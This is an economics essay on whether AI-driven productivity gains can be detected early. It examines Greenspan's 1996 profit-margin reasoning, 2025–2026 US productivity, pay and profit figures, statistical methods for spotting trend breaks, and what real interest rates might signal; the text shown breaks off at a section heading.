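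Had Greenspan been wrong about productivity, the Fed's decision not to raise rates in September 1996 would probably have done little damage. One critic of the decision, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance*, wanted an increase from 5.25% to 5.5%, which the FOMC made six months later, in March 1997. Policy was fairly tight throughout. Because inflation fell and the policy rate did not, the real rate rose to around 3% in 1997, comparable to its peak during the tightening of 1994–95. The FOMC did not cut rates until the financial turmoil of late 1998. In *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, Furman (2026) argues that, contrary to the popular story, Greenspan used his insight as a reason to hold off on raising rates, not to argue for cutting them. Goolsbee made a similar point in an earlier article in Fortune (2026).

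More was at stake over a longer period. Unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997, well below the level at which Fed staff had expected inflation to accelerate. A committee that trusted that estimate would probably have raised rates several times. A real rate of 3% was also less restrictive than it looks if the neutral rate had risen, as the staff's later estimates suggest it did from 1994.

Greenspan's clearest achievement was recognizing in 1996 that the official productivity figures were too low, which he did by comparing statistics that could not all be right. He was also right that computers would raise trend productivity growth, but he had no way to know when. Similar optimism in the early 1980s, also based on strong productivity growth after a recession, had proved wrong.

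## What can profit margins and unit labor costs reveal?

In 1996 Greenspan concluded that official productivity figures were too low because pay growth had picked up, inflation had not, and firms were still earning good profits. His reasoning rests on an accounting identity that we can apply to current data. The identity also shows when the method fails, as it does badly on the US figures for 2026.

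### The unit-cost identity

When a business sells a unit of output, the money goes to its workers, to its other costs or to its owners:

price = unit labor cost + other unit costs + unit profit

The workshop in the earlier example sells a unit for $4, of which $3 is labor cost, 60 cents is other costs and 40 cents is profit. Economists apply the same equation to a whole sector using value added, which is the sector's sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from others. The price is then the sector's deflator, and the other costs are mostly depreciation, interest and taxes on production and imports.

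Unit labor cost is hourly pay divided by output per hour. The labor share is unit labor cost divided by price, which in the workshop is 75%. Putting these together gives:

labor share = hourly pay ÷ (price × output per hour)

For small changes, this means that:

growth of labor share = growth of hourly pay − growth of prices − growth of productivity

Suppose hourly pay grows 4% a year and prices grow 2%. If the labor share stays the same, productivity must be growing 2%. If productivity is growing only 0.5%, as in the official figures, the labor share must be rising by 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5% a year. At that rate, a labor share of 65% would reach 70% in five years. If other costs kept their share of income, profits that started at 10% of income would fall to 5%, a drop large enough for owners to notice. If firms report steady margins instead, at least one of the figures is wrong, and productivity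 is a likely candidate because it is the hardest to measure.

Statisticians could arrive at 0.5% by overstating inflation or by missing some of what firms sell:

| Annual growth | True figures | If they overstate inflation | If they miss sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Prices | 2% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Productivity | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Labor share | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

The labor share is a ratio of dollar amounts and doesn't depend on the deflator, so official figures still agree with one another when statisticians overstate inflation. Policymakers therefore can't detect the error from steady margins alone. They also need separate evidence on prices, such as the 1996 reports that competition kept firms from raising them.

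If statisticians miss sales, the labor share they calculate rises while companies' own accounts show healthy profits. National accountants can look for this error by comparing GDP, which they build mainly from spending, with gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up the wages, profits and other income earned from production. The two totals should be equal. BEA estimated that real GDI grew 4.4% and real GDP 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so this comparison shows no sign of missing output.

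### Margins in July 1996

Greenspan mentioned the puzzle publicly two months before the September 1996 rate decision. On July 18, he told the Senate Banking Committee that profit margins had "held up far later into this economic expansion than is the norm" (*The Federal Reserve's semiannual monetary policy report*, 1996). Margins usually shrink late in an expansion because unit labor costs start to rise faster than prices. Workers become scarce, so pay rises faster, and productivity growth slows as firms use up their slack. By July 1996 the economy had been growing for five years and unemployment was 5.3%. Wage growth had picked up, though by less than past experience would predict. Consumer prices excluding food and energy had risen at a 2.8% annual rate over six months, about half a point less than a year earlier.

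He told the senators that new technology, global competition and workers' fear of losing their jobs would hold down inflation only temporarily. At some point, he said, workers would stop giving up raises for job security, and faster wage growth could then squeeze profit margins and push up prices. He did not say that productivity growth had risen.

Job insecurity is a good explanation for slow wage growth, but it can't reconcile fast wage growth with a low productivity figure, because the identity uses workers' actual pay. If insecurity cuts pay growth from 4% to 3% while prices grow 2% and margins hold steady, implied productivity growth falls from 2% to 1%. Insecurity does make widening margins harder to interpret, since firms that pay less and charge the same earn more without becoming more productive.

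Greenspan also warned that average hourly earnings had grown faster that spring partly because employment had shifted toward high-paying industries such as durable goods manufacturing. Such a shift raises average pay even if nobody gets a raise, but it raises unit labor costs only if the workers in those industries don't produce correspondingly more. So the pay and productivity figures used to calculate unit labor costs have to cover the same workers.

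### Slifman and Corrado's missing productivity

Lawrence Slifman and Carol Corrado, the Fed economists whose 1996 study Greenspan relied on, did the unit-cost accounting separately for different parts of the business sector. They subtracted BEA's quarterly accounts for most corporations from its accounts for business as a whole, which left the noncorporate businesses (sole proprietorships and partnerships), including many law firms, medical practices and repair shops. These accounted for just under a quarter of nonfarm business activity, and nearly half of their income came from services.

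For the six years to the second quarter of 1996, the accounts gave these annual growth rates:

| Sector | Output per hour | Unit labor costs |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing corporations | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Other nonfinancial corporations | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Financial corporations | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Noncorporate businesses | −0.5% | 5.0% |
| All nonfarm business | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Businesses whose unit labor costs rise 5% a year must raise their prices about as fast or lose their profits. Noncorporate owners' income had held up as a share of output, so the accounts could balance only if noncorporate prices had risen quickly. In the accounts, the noncorporate deflator rose 6.7% a year from 1976, compared with 4% for corporations. Over 20 years, that gap would make noncorporate output about two-thirds more expensive relative to corporate output.

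Slifman and Corrado considered whether productivity could really have fallen for two decades in businesses that stayed profitable. Some businesses have customers who will pay almost any price, or have patents and other barriers that keep competitors out. The most successful small firms also tend to incorporate, which removes them from the noncorporate group. But Slifman and Corrado doubted that any of this was common enough to explain the decline.

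They then looked for errors in the data and found that missing sales explained a little. GDP had exceeded measured income by $58 billion in 1993, but by the second quarter of 1996 income exceeded GDP by $51 billion. Using income instead of GDP raised productivity growth for all nonfarm business in the 1990s from 0.9% to 1.2%, still far below the 2.8% of 1960–73. They thought it more likely that the deflators overstated inflation in services.

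Their industry figures make that plausible. Measured output per hour fell 1.8% a year in health services between 1977 and 1994, and 2.8% a year in legal services. If the legal figure were right, an hour of work in a law office would have produced 38% less in 1994 than in 1977, when most lawyers did not yet have a computer.

To see how much this might matter, Slifman and Corrado assumed that productivity had been flat in 17 service-producing industries where measured productivity had fallen. Under that assumption, total productivity growth over the previous two decades was nearly half a percentage point a year higher, and inflation was lower by the same amount. The reduction in inflation was within the range of other economists' estimates of the bias in the consumer price index. If productivity in those industries had been rising, the correction would have to be larger.

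The method has two weaknesses. The noncorporate sector is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the corporate figures creates an opposite error in the noncorporate ones. Slifman and Corrado found signs that a small part of noncorporate output was counted as corporate in the 1990s. Their measure of profitability also includes what owners earn for their own work, so a steady figure doesn't necessarily mean a steady profit margin. But neither problem makes the decline in legal services credible.

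A larger limitation is that the error predates the 1990s, so correcting it does not reveal an acceleration. Measured noncorporate productivity also fell 0.5% a year in the 1980s and 1.9% a year in the late 1970s. Adding half a percentage point to every year raises business productivity growth from 1.1% to 1.6% for the 1980s and from 0.9% to 1.4% for the 1990s, which is still a slight slowdown. In nonfinancial corporations, where measurement was better, productivity growth also slowed, from 1.8% a year to 1.5%. The only hint that the error grew is that measured productivity in services fell 1.1% a year in 1990–94, compared with 0.5% in the 1980s, but four years of data are too few to rely on.

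### Baker's objection

The economist Dean Baker argues that the usual account of Greenspan's insight makes no sense. In The New York Times's version, Greenspan saw that the economy could grow faster than people thought because productivity was rising faster than the official statistics implied. But if the statistics understated productivity growth, Baker argues, they also understated economic growth.

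Suppose the labor force and hours worked both grow 1% a year and official productivity grows 1%. By official figures, output grows 2%, which is also the fastest rate the economy can sustain. If productivity is actually growing 2%, then output growth and the sustainable rate are both 3%. The correction raises both rates equally, so the economy is still growing as fast as it can sustain.

Baker is right about this, and the point also applies to inflation. If the error comes from the deflator, true inflation is lower than reported by the same amount. If the error stays the same size every year, a central bank learns nothing new from it about how far unemployment can fall before measured inflation speeds up. Baker says the real dispute in the mid-1990s was over that limit, which economists widely put at 6% unemployment.

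But an acceleration in productivity is relevant to that dispute. Suppose pay grows 4% and productivity 1%, so unit labor costs and prices both grow 3%. Productivity growth then rises to 2%. Workers and employers take time to notice, so pay still grows 4%, and inflation slows to 2%. Unemployment can now fall until pay grows 5%, which brings inflation back to 3%. It can stay that low without pushing inflation above 3% until workers come to expect pay that matches the new productivity trend.

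Slifman and Corrado's half point was therefore a poor reason to leave interest rates alone, though a recent acceleration would have been a good one. Greenspan's testimony was closer to Baker's view than to the newspaper's. He told the senators that the Fed had no firm judgment about how fast output could grow and instead responded to evidence of strain.

Baker's objection matters less to someone who wants to know whether AI is transforming the economy. Regardless of what the central bank should do, that person needs the true growth rate, and a statistic that understates both output and productivity doesn't show it.

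### The figures for 2025 and 2026

BLS publishes the full unit-cost accounts for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of US GDP. Its release of September 3, 2026 gave these growth rates:

| | Productivity | Hourly pay | Unit labor costs | Prices | Unit profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, annual average | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 18.6% |
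| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 2.2% | 1.9% | −0.3% | 7.3% | 43.0% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 17.8% |

Greenspan's method works well for 2025. Pay grew 4.4% and prices 1.9%, which implies productivity growth of 2.5%, close to the official 2.9%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, pay grew 3.5% and prices 4.3%, which implies that productivity fell 0.8%, while the official figure is growth of 3.1%. The method assumes a steady labor share, but these companies' labor share fell by almost 4% that year. The labor share in the whole nonfarm business sector was down to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

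In the same table, labor and other costs together rose 1.4% per unit, while profits per unit rose 17.8%. Since prices rose 4.3% overall, profits must have grown from about 18% of the price at the start of the year to about 20% at the end. Profits therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the price increase.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the rise in unit profits to productivity. Unit profits hardly grew in 2025, when productivity growth was strong, and rose sharply in the first half of 2026, when it was slower. Tariffs may explain part of the delay. According to Axios' *The U.S. economy's tariff refund cushion* (2026), they squeezed profits until the courts struck them down. Unit costs other than labor rose 4.2% in 2025, faster than prices, so tariffs could have absorbed some of what firms saved through higher productivity. But the end of a tariff doesn't explain prices rising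 at a 7.3% annual rate. Higher energy prices during the Iran war probably explain some of that, since they raise the profits of US oil producers. Unit profits last grew faster over a year in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

These figures also predate a revision to GDP. At the end of September, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 2.2%, up from the 1.5% estimate available to BLS.

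Unit labor costs in nonfarm business fell at a 0.7% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America, though they rose 2.7% in manufacturing. BEA has since revised GDP growth up, which would make the overall fall larger if the estimates of hours and pay don't change. But one quarter of falling unit labor costs is not unusual. They fell at a 2.9% rate in the second quarter of 2025, after rising at a 7.3% rate in the first. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compared with 2.2% over the year to the second quarter.

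Profits kept rising too. BEA estimated on November 25 that corporate profits from current production rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after a rise of $384 billion in the second. They are now very large by any definition:

- EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reported earnings of $4.42 trillion, 23% more than a year earlier, while GDP in dollars grew 6%. A year earlier they were about 11.5% of GDP.
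- Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, thought it a bad bet that they would soar from there.
- Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, put profits after tax at 12.2% of GDP, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024.

Baker puts the US profit share at 5.8% in 2000, after five years of the country's fastest productivity growth in decades. The share later roughly doubled, although productivity grew only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The level of the profit share is therefore weak evidence of how fast productivity is growing.

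### Market power and tariffs

Companies can widen their margins by charging more as well as by producing more cheaply. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, attributes high profits to dominant companies, weaker unions, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and lower interest costs, EconoTimes reported. Baker gives a similar list and adds longer and stronger patents and copyrights. None of these factors requires workers to produce more per hour.

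Margins were also rising well before generative AI could have had much effect. In *The Surprising Resilience of Corporate Profit Margins*, Anna Kovner and Lorelei Lin (2026) found that the median US public company's gross margin (sales minus the direct cost of the goods sold, as a share of sales) rose by about three percentage points over a decade that included a pandemic, wars and tariffs. A shift toward high-margin services cannot explain all of the rise, because average margins also rose by more than a tenth within the five largest industries. Analysts today therefore have to check whether margins are rising faster than they already were, whereas Greenspan could use steady margins as his baseline.

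Growing market power can make productivity growth look lower or higher than it is. Suppose pay grows 4% a year, productivity grows 1%, and firms use their market power to raise prices 4%. The labor share then falls 1% a year. An analyst who assumes a steady labor share would subtract price growth from pay growth and estimate productivity growth of zero, which is one percentage point too low. Another analyst, who looks only at margins and takes their widening as a sign of better technology, would conclude that productivity growth has risen when it hasn't changed.

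Tariff refunds also distort margins. By mid-August 2026 the government had returned more than $100 billion to companies. Fortune (2026) reported that 40 large companies had recorded $9.6 billion of refunds in their results, including almost $2.2 billion at Apple. BEA treats the full $166 billion owed as a one-time transfer in the first quarter, so the refunds don't add to official profits. Company reports are an attractive early signal because they come out weeks before BEA's profit figures, but in 2026 they include refunds unrelated to production.

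Some firms will also use the refunds to hold prices down. PepsiCo's chief financial officer said the refunds would help offset higher commodity costs, according to Axios. Even if its productivity hasn't changed, a company that does this shows rising pay, steady prices and healthy margins, the combination that persuaded Greenspan in 1996.

### Profits from selling AI

AI also raises profits at the companies that build and supply it, long before their customers become more productive. Baker calculates that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronic products and 270% in the information industry, while nominal GDP rose 53.5%. These two industries include many of the chip designers, software firms and cloud companies that sell AI. But profits also rose 292% in chemicals (largely drugs), 590% in fossil fuels and 111% in retail, so AI explains at most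 part of the rise in profits.

Accounting rules exaggerate the effect during a buildout. Suppose a chip designer makes a processor for $10,000, sells it for $40,000, and books the $30,000 profit immediately. The cloud company that buys it counts it as an investment and spreads the cost over five years, at $8,000 a year. In the first year their combined profits rise by $22,000, even if the processor is unused. If the cloud company then stops buying, the designer's profit disappears but the cloud company's $8,000 annual charges continue. High total profits during an investment boom therefore show that companies expect AI to pay off, but are weak evidence that it has.

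Margins at companies that use AI but don't sell it would be better evidence. If an insurer uses AI to handle more claims with the same staff, its unit labor costs fall, and its margin widens until competition forces it to cut prices. In a very competitive industry, customers get most of the benefit, so margins could stay flat while productivity rises rapidly. The savings would then appear in lower prices, if statisticians measured those correctly.

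BLS figures allow a rough version of Slifman and Corrado's subtraction for these businesses. Nonfinancial corporations produce about two-thirds of nonfarm business output. Their productivity rose 2.9% in 2025, compared with 2.1% for the whole sector, which implies growth of only about 0.5% for the remaining businesses, including banks, insurers and most law partnerships. Many of these are natural customers for AI, so the statistics may be missing gains there. But even if their productivity had grown as fast as the corporations', growth for the whole sector would have been 2.9%, which is good by historical standards but far from transformative.

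### When pay stops following productivity

Greenspan's method depends on pay eventually rising with productivity, which keeps the labor share roughly steady. AI that replaces workers could keep pay from rising with productivity. Suppose productivity grows 6% a year and prices grow 1%, but pay grows only 2% because AI can do much of the work people do. The labor share then falls about 5% a year. An analyst who assumes a steady labor share would subtract price growth from pay growth and calculate productivity growth of 2 − 1 = 1%. The method would thus miss most of the growth in the case policymakers most need to detect.

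The falling labor share would itself be a warning. If it fell 5% a year, it would drop from 52.8% to about 41% in five years, far outside its range since 1947. The recent fall was not much slower, at about 3.5% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, so its cause is worth investigating.

Under this identity, the labor share falls when productivity grows faster than real pay, either because productivity growth is unusually fast or because real pay growth is unusually slow. In the official figures for nonfarm business that year, the unusual change was the fall in real pay. Productivity grew 2.2%, almost exactly its average since 1947. Pay grew 3.7% while the sector's prices rose 5.0%, so pay adjusted for those prices fell about 1.3%.

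That reading depends on the deflator. If the sector's prices had risen only 3%, productivity growth would have been about 4.2% and real pay would have risen slightly. The labor share would still have fallen by the same amount. That would look like the start of an AI boom whose gains had not yet reached workers. The profit figures can't rule out a two-point error in one year, but it seems unlikely, because consumer prices rose nearly 4% over the same period and energy, which caused some of the inflation, is easy to price.

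Profits by industry show whether margins are widening at companies that use AI or only at those that sell it, and whether oil companies account for the rest of the increase. But these figures are among the last to come out. When BEA published total profits for the third quarter of 2026, eight weeks after the quarter ended, the latest industry figures were still for the second quarter.

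## How long does it take to tell a new trend from noise?

Even if agencies could publish perfect figures on the day a quarter ended, policymakers would struggle to see the productivity trend in them, because output per hour really does grow fast in some quarters and shrink in others. The trend becomes clear only after those swings average out, which can take years.

*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) shows that estimates of underlying growth can change even when the measured growth rate barely does. The official estimate of US total factor productivity growth in 2010 stayed near 3% in release after release. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for Congress, first put that year's underlying growth at 1.2%, later cut its estimate to 0.6%, and in March 2021 raised it to 3.0%. CBO made these revisions because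 it changed its view of how much of the growth was cyclical.

### Signal and noise

Suppose quarterly productivity growth, stated as an annual rate, differs from its trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the trend is 1.5%, growth will be between −1.5% and 4.5% in about two-thirds of quarters. Averaging over several quarters reduces the noise. If each quarter's noise is independent, the average of n quarters has a standard error (its typical distance from the true trend) of 3 ÷ √n percentage points.

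Economists often ask for a change of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously, since chance alone produces a rise that large only about 2% of the time. This gives a simple formula:

quarters needed = (2 × noise ÷ rise in trend)²

A one-point rise takes (6 ÷ 1)² = 36 quarters, or nine years, to detect. A five-point rise takes (6 ÷ 5)² = 1.44 quarters, which rounds up to two. The table gives the wait in quarters for three levels of noise.

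| Rise in trend | Noise of 1.5 points | Noise of 3 points | Noise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9 | 36 | 64 |
| 1.5 points | 4 | 16 | 29 |
| 2 points | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* puts average productivity growth at 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% from 1996 to 2006. By these figures, the acceleration of the 1990s was about 1.5 points, larger than the 0.8 points estimated for 1995–2000 alone. With noise of 3 points, a rise of 1.5 points starting in early 1995 would have passed the test at the end of 1998.

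Even these waits are too short. After 36 quarters, a true one-point rise has only a 50% chance of measuring at least two standard errors. Raising that chance to 84% takes 81 quarters. The formula also assumes that economists know the old trend exactly. If they have to estimate it from the 22 years before the change, the wait for a one-point rise increases from 36 quarters to 61.

The noise in productivity growth depends on the period. Kahn and Rich put the standard deviation of quarterly growth at nearly 4 percentage points for 1947 to 2006. In 43% of those quarters, productivity either shrank or grew at a rate above 5%. Goto and colleagues' annual figures, which run to 2022, have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.6 points. Averaging four independent quarters halves the noise, so the annual figure is roughly consistent with a quarterly standard deviation of 3 points.

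Growth has varied less in recent quarters. It was 4.1%, 4.9% and 1.8% in the last three quarters of 2025, then 1.4% and 3.6% in the second and third quarters of 2026, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If noise stayed that low, a one-point rise in growth would take nine quarters to detect, but five quarters without a recession are a poor guide to the next ten years. The jump from 1.4% to 3.6% is within the normal range of variation at any of these noise levels.

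### What revisions add

First estimates of productivity are less reliable than first estimates of output or employment. *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) gives two reasons. Output and hours usually rise and fall together, so productivity varies less than output, and an error of the same size is larger relative to that variation. Revisions to output and hours are also less closely correlated than the published figures, so subtracting hours growth from output growth doesn't cancel the errors.

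Goto and colleagues measured the size of revisions to annual estimates. For labor productivity, the first and last figures typically differ by about one percentage point. Almost none of this revision comes with the second release. Revisions between the first and fifth years are typically about 0.6 points, and those after the fifth year are just as large.

These numbers imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between first and final annual estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (Van Norden, 2010) found nearly the same correlation for growth in Canadian output per worker: 0.79 over one year, 0.86 over two years and 0.80 over four. For a single quarter, it was only 0.58. First estimates are therefore a fair guide to growth over a year but a poor guide to growth over a quarter.

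Data from later years still reduce uncertainty about a year's trend more than revisions to that year's estimate do. Goto and colleagues built a model that treats each release as an imperfect measure of true growth, and true growth as a slowly changing trend plus a temporary cycle. They then tracked how uncertainty about one year's trend falls as data arrive. If uncertainty about the trend in labor productivity starts at 100, the first estimate for the year reduces it to 81, and all the revisions to that estimate reduce it to 67. Twelve more years of data reduce it to 26. These figures are variances, so the margin of error is still about half what it was at the start.

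### Break tests

The most formal way to look for a new trend is a break test. A researcher picks a date, estimates growth before and after it, and measures how much better two growth rates fit the data than one. If the date is unknown, the researcher tries every date and keeps the one with the largest improvement. Trying many dates makes a false positive more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Modern break tests therefore require a larger improvement in fit. Researchers also usually exclude break dates in the first and last 15% of the data, because a growth rate estimated from a few observations is unreliable.

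Excluding the last 15% of the data prevents the test from detecting recent breaks. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) tested for breaks in productivity in durable goods manufacturing, using monthly data that began in 1947. Under the 15% rule, Hansen could not have tested for a break at the start of 1995 until the middle of 2003. He excluded only the last 5%, or 33 months, and found a break in the mid-1990s. The estimated date was around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others. He found no break in the early 1970s.

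Van Norden checked this shortcut by simulating data that contained no break. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% found a break about 8.5% of the time, though Hansen's evidence was still strong enough after correcting for this. A bigger limitation is that durable goods include computers, and economists disputed at the time whether productivity had accelerated anywhere else. Van Norden quotes Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen, who wrote that as late as 1998, normal statistical tests still indicated that the rise in productivity across the whole economy was due to the business cycle.

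A newer test checks whether the most recent quarters are unusually far from what earlier ones would predict. Van Norden simulated its performance for Canada, where the trend was 1.4% and quarterly noise since the late 1980s was about 1.7 points. The test had a 50% chance of detecting a 0.7-point rise after about 20 quarters, a 1.4-point rise after six and a 2.8-point rise in fewer than four. The simple formula gives 24, six and two quarters, so it is a reasonable guide.

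The test did worse on actual Canadian data. Most of the breaks it detected appeared during recessions, and the evidence for them tended to vanish abruptly when new data came in. One apparent break in early 1999 held up until a GDP revision in May 2002 erased it.

### Gradual updating

Forecasters rarely announce a break. They usually move their estimate of the trend a little each year, and Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that a one-line rule describes this well:

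new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The weight of 0.115 reflects how much the trend has usually varied relative to the noise. If the old estimate is 1.5% and productivity grows 4.5% in a year, the new estimate is about 1.85%. If the trend rises by one percentage point and stays there, the estimate rises by half a point in just under six years and by 0.7 points in ten.

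Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the figures that economists had each January. The estimate was 1.3% in 1995, fell to 1.0% in 1997 and was only 1.4% in 1999. It reached 1.9% in 2000, five years after the acceleration began. Professional forecasters' published estimates changed direction at almost the same times.

They also ran the rule on data as revised by 2004, which is close to testing it on accurate figures. The estimate was 1.7% in 1995 and 1.9% in 2000. Better data would have removed the misleading dip, but the estimate would still have risen by only 0.2 percentage points in five years.

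For the 1970s slowdown, the rule gave an estimate of 2.7% in January 1974 and 1.9% a year later, during a deep recession. The estimate recovered slightly and then fell to 1.4% by 1980. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate more slowly, from 2.8% to 2.4% in 1974, to 2.1% in 1977 and to 1.5% in 1979, about six years after the slowdown began.

If the trend rose by five points, the rule's estimate would rise by only 1.1 points after two years, although the simple test could detect the change in two quarters. The rule's weight comes from a period in which the trend never moved that much, so forecasters who adjust at their usual pace would badly underestimate a transformative acceleration.

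### Adding consumption and pay

Kahn and Rich tried to detect a new trend sooner by combining data on productivity, or output per hour, with data on real hourly pay and consumption per hour worked. Over long periods, all three should grow at the same rate, because growth in pay and consumption ultimately comes from productivity growth. Each series has its own noise, so a change that appears in all three is more likely to be a change in the trend. They also used hours worked to help separate out the business cycle. *Tracking the new economy*, an earlier version of this work, found that productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of a change.

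Their model assumes the economy follows one of two trends, high growth of 2.9% a year or low growth of 1.3%, and estimates the probability of each. Using all the data to 2006, the model puts the switch to low growth in 1973 and the return to high growth in 1997. They also ran the model on only the data available each August, to see what it would have shown at the time. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998 and was close to its final value by 1999.

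Kahn and Rich count this as a conclusive signal within two years. But most economists date the acceleration to about 1995, which makes the delay closer to four years. Kahn and Rich could not run the same check on the 1970s because their old data sets start in 1993.

| Method | 1970s slowdown | 1990s acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Break test (Hansen), durable goods only | Not found, even in 2001 | Found in 2001 |
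| Gradual updating (Edge and colleagues) | Large fall in January 1975, low point in 1980 | Clear rise in January 2000 |
| Regime switching (Kahn and Rich) | 1973 in hindsight, no real-time check | First sign in August 1998, near certainty in August 1999 |

The model's later record was less impressive. In mid-2005 it began to signal a return to low growth because real pay was growing slowly. BLS then revised pay upward and the signal faded. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich called it a "false alarm" and put the probability of low growth below 5%. Van Norden tracked the New York Fed's published updates of the model. The estimated probability that growth was low in the first quarter of 2006 was well under 10% as of September 2006, well over 95% by December 2008 and under 60% fifteen months later. Productivity grew only 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, so the signal that Kahn and Rich dismissed was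 probably right.

Two of the model's assumptions could also fail in an AI boom. It has no regime above 2.9%, so it could report a high probability of fast growth without distinguishing 3% from 10%. If AI replaced workers, pay could stop following productivity, and slow pay growth might then count as evidence of a weak trend in the model.

Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella are more optimistic about using many series at once. In *Following the Trend*, they report that their model, which lets both long-run GDP growth and the size of business cycles change over time, detects shifts promptly and reliably in real-time data. Goto and colleagues, who use only productivity data, found that early estimates lagged real changes by a few years and sometimes showed false changes around recessions.

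### False alarms

The productivity surge after the recession of the early 1980s led FOMC members to debate how much inflation risk to accept on the chance that the gains would last (Anderson and Kliesen). The gains did not last. Gordon and Sayed (2024) report in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* that productivity grew 1.7% a year in the 1980s, less than in any earlier decade back to 1889.

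Larger false alarms followed in 2009 and 2020. By Gordon and Sayed's figures, business productivity grew 6.6% in 2009 but only 1.1% a year on average from 2010 to 2019. It grew 5.6% in 2020, then fell at an annual rate of 0.5% over the next two years.

The 2009 surge would have easily passed the two-standard-error test. It was 4.2 points above the 1950–2009 average. Quarterly noise of 3 points gives a standard error of 1.5 points for a year, so independent noise would produce such a year about once in 400 years. But the noise is clearly not independent, and Gordon and Sayed trace much of it to the time firms take to hire and fire.

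Hiring and training workers is expensive, and so is losing skilled ones, so firms wait to see whether a change in demand will last before hiring or cutting staff. Suppose output rises 3% in one quarter and stays there, while firms add 1% to hours in that quarter and in each of the next two. Productivity rises about 2% in the first quarter (8% at an annual rate), then falls about 1% in each of the next two (−4% at an annual rate) and ends where it started. A recovery with several strong quarters in a row can keep productivity growth high for longer, as in the early 1980s.

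In an ordinary recession the same delay lowers productivity, but in 2009 and 2020 measured productivity rose. Demand collapsed so suddenly that firms cut hours by much more than they normally would for such a fall in output. In 2009 these excess layoffs were concentrated in manufacturing, construction and finance. Firms then rehired gradually, which held productivity growth down for years. Gordon and Sayed estimate that without this effect, productivity would have grown 1.9% a year in 2010–19 instead of 1.1%. The false alarm thus led to a second error, because many economists mistook the decade of slow growth for lasting stagnation.

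In 2020 the mix of industries also changed. Suppose half of all hours are worked in offices that produce $100 an hour and half in restaurants that produce $30, for an average of $65. If half the restaurant hours disappear, the average rises to about $77, although nobody has become more productive. Gordon and Sayed remove this effect with an index that holds each industry's weight fixed.

Checking output and hours separately would have exposed the productivity surges of 2009 and 2020 as noise, because output collapsed both times. A five-point rise in trend productivity growth should come with rapidly rising output, unless firms cut hours almost as fast as productivity rises. A strong recovery is harder to rule out because output rises then too, so policymakers would have to wait for hiring to catch up. That probably extends the wait to identify an explosive acceleration from two quarters to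 about a year.

AI could cause the same kind of false alarm. If firms laid off workers because they expected AI to replace them, productivity would jump before anyone knew whether AI could do the work. It would fall back if the firms had to rehire.

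## Do long-term interest rates give early warning?

Output, hours, pay and profits describe production that has already happened, while bond yields depend on what investors expect. Yields also change every trading day, and no agency revises them. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are close to a real interest rate. Some mature in 30 years. If investors think transformative AI is likely within that time, TIPS yields should move long before output does.

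In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates would rise steeply if investors expected AI either to make people rich or to kill them.

### Growth, extinction and saving

Take a couple who are saving for retirement in 20 years. If they learn that AI will make them ten times richer by then, an extra dollar will matter much less to them in retirement than it does now, so they save less or even borrow. They also stop saving if they learn that AI will probably have killed everyone by then. When many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract the savings that remain. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would lower them while growth might raise them.

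For uncertain growth with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the standard model gives this formula:

real interest rate = impatience + (risk aversion × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction − (½ × risk aversion² × variance of growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year from now. Growth means growth in consumption per person. Risk aversion here also measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. The last term reflects that people save more when they are unsure of their future income, which lowers interest rates.

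With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1 and certain growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. Adding a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4%. Certain growth of 30% instead of 2%, which is Chow and colleagues' benchmark for transformative AI, raises it from 3% to 31%. A real rate of 31% would be obvious, but investors are not certain of such growth, and a mere chance of it raises the rate much less.

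### A 20% chance of a boom

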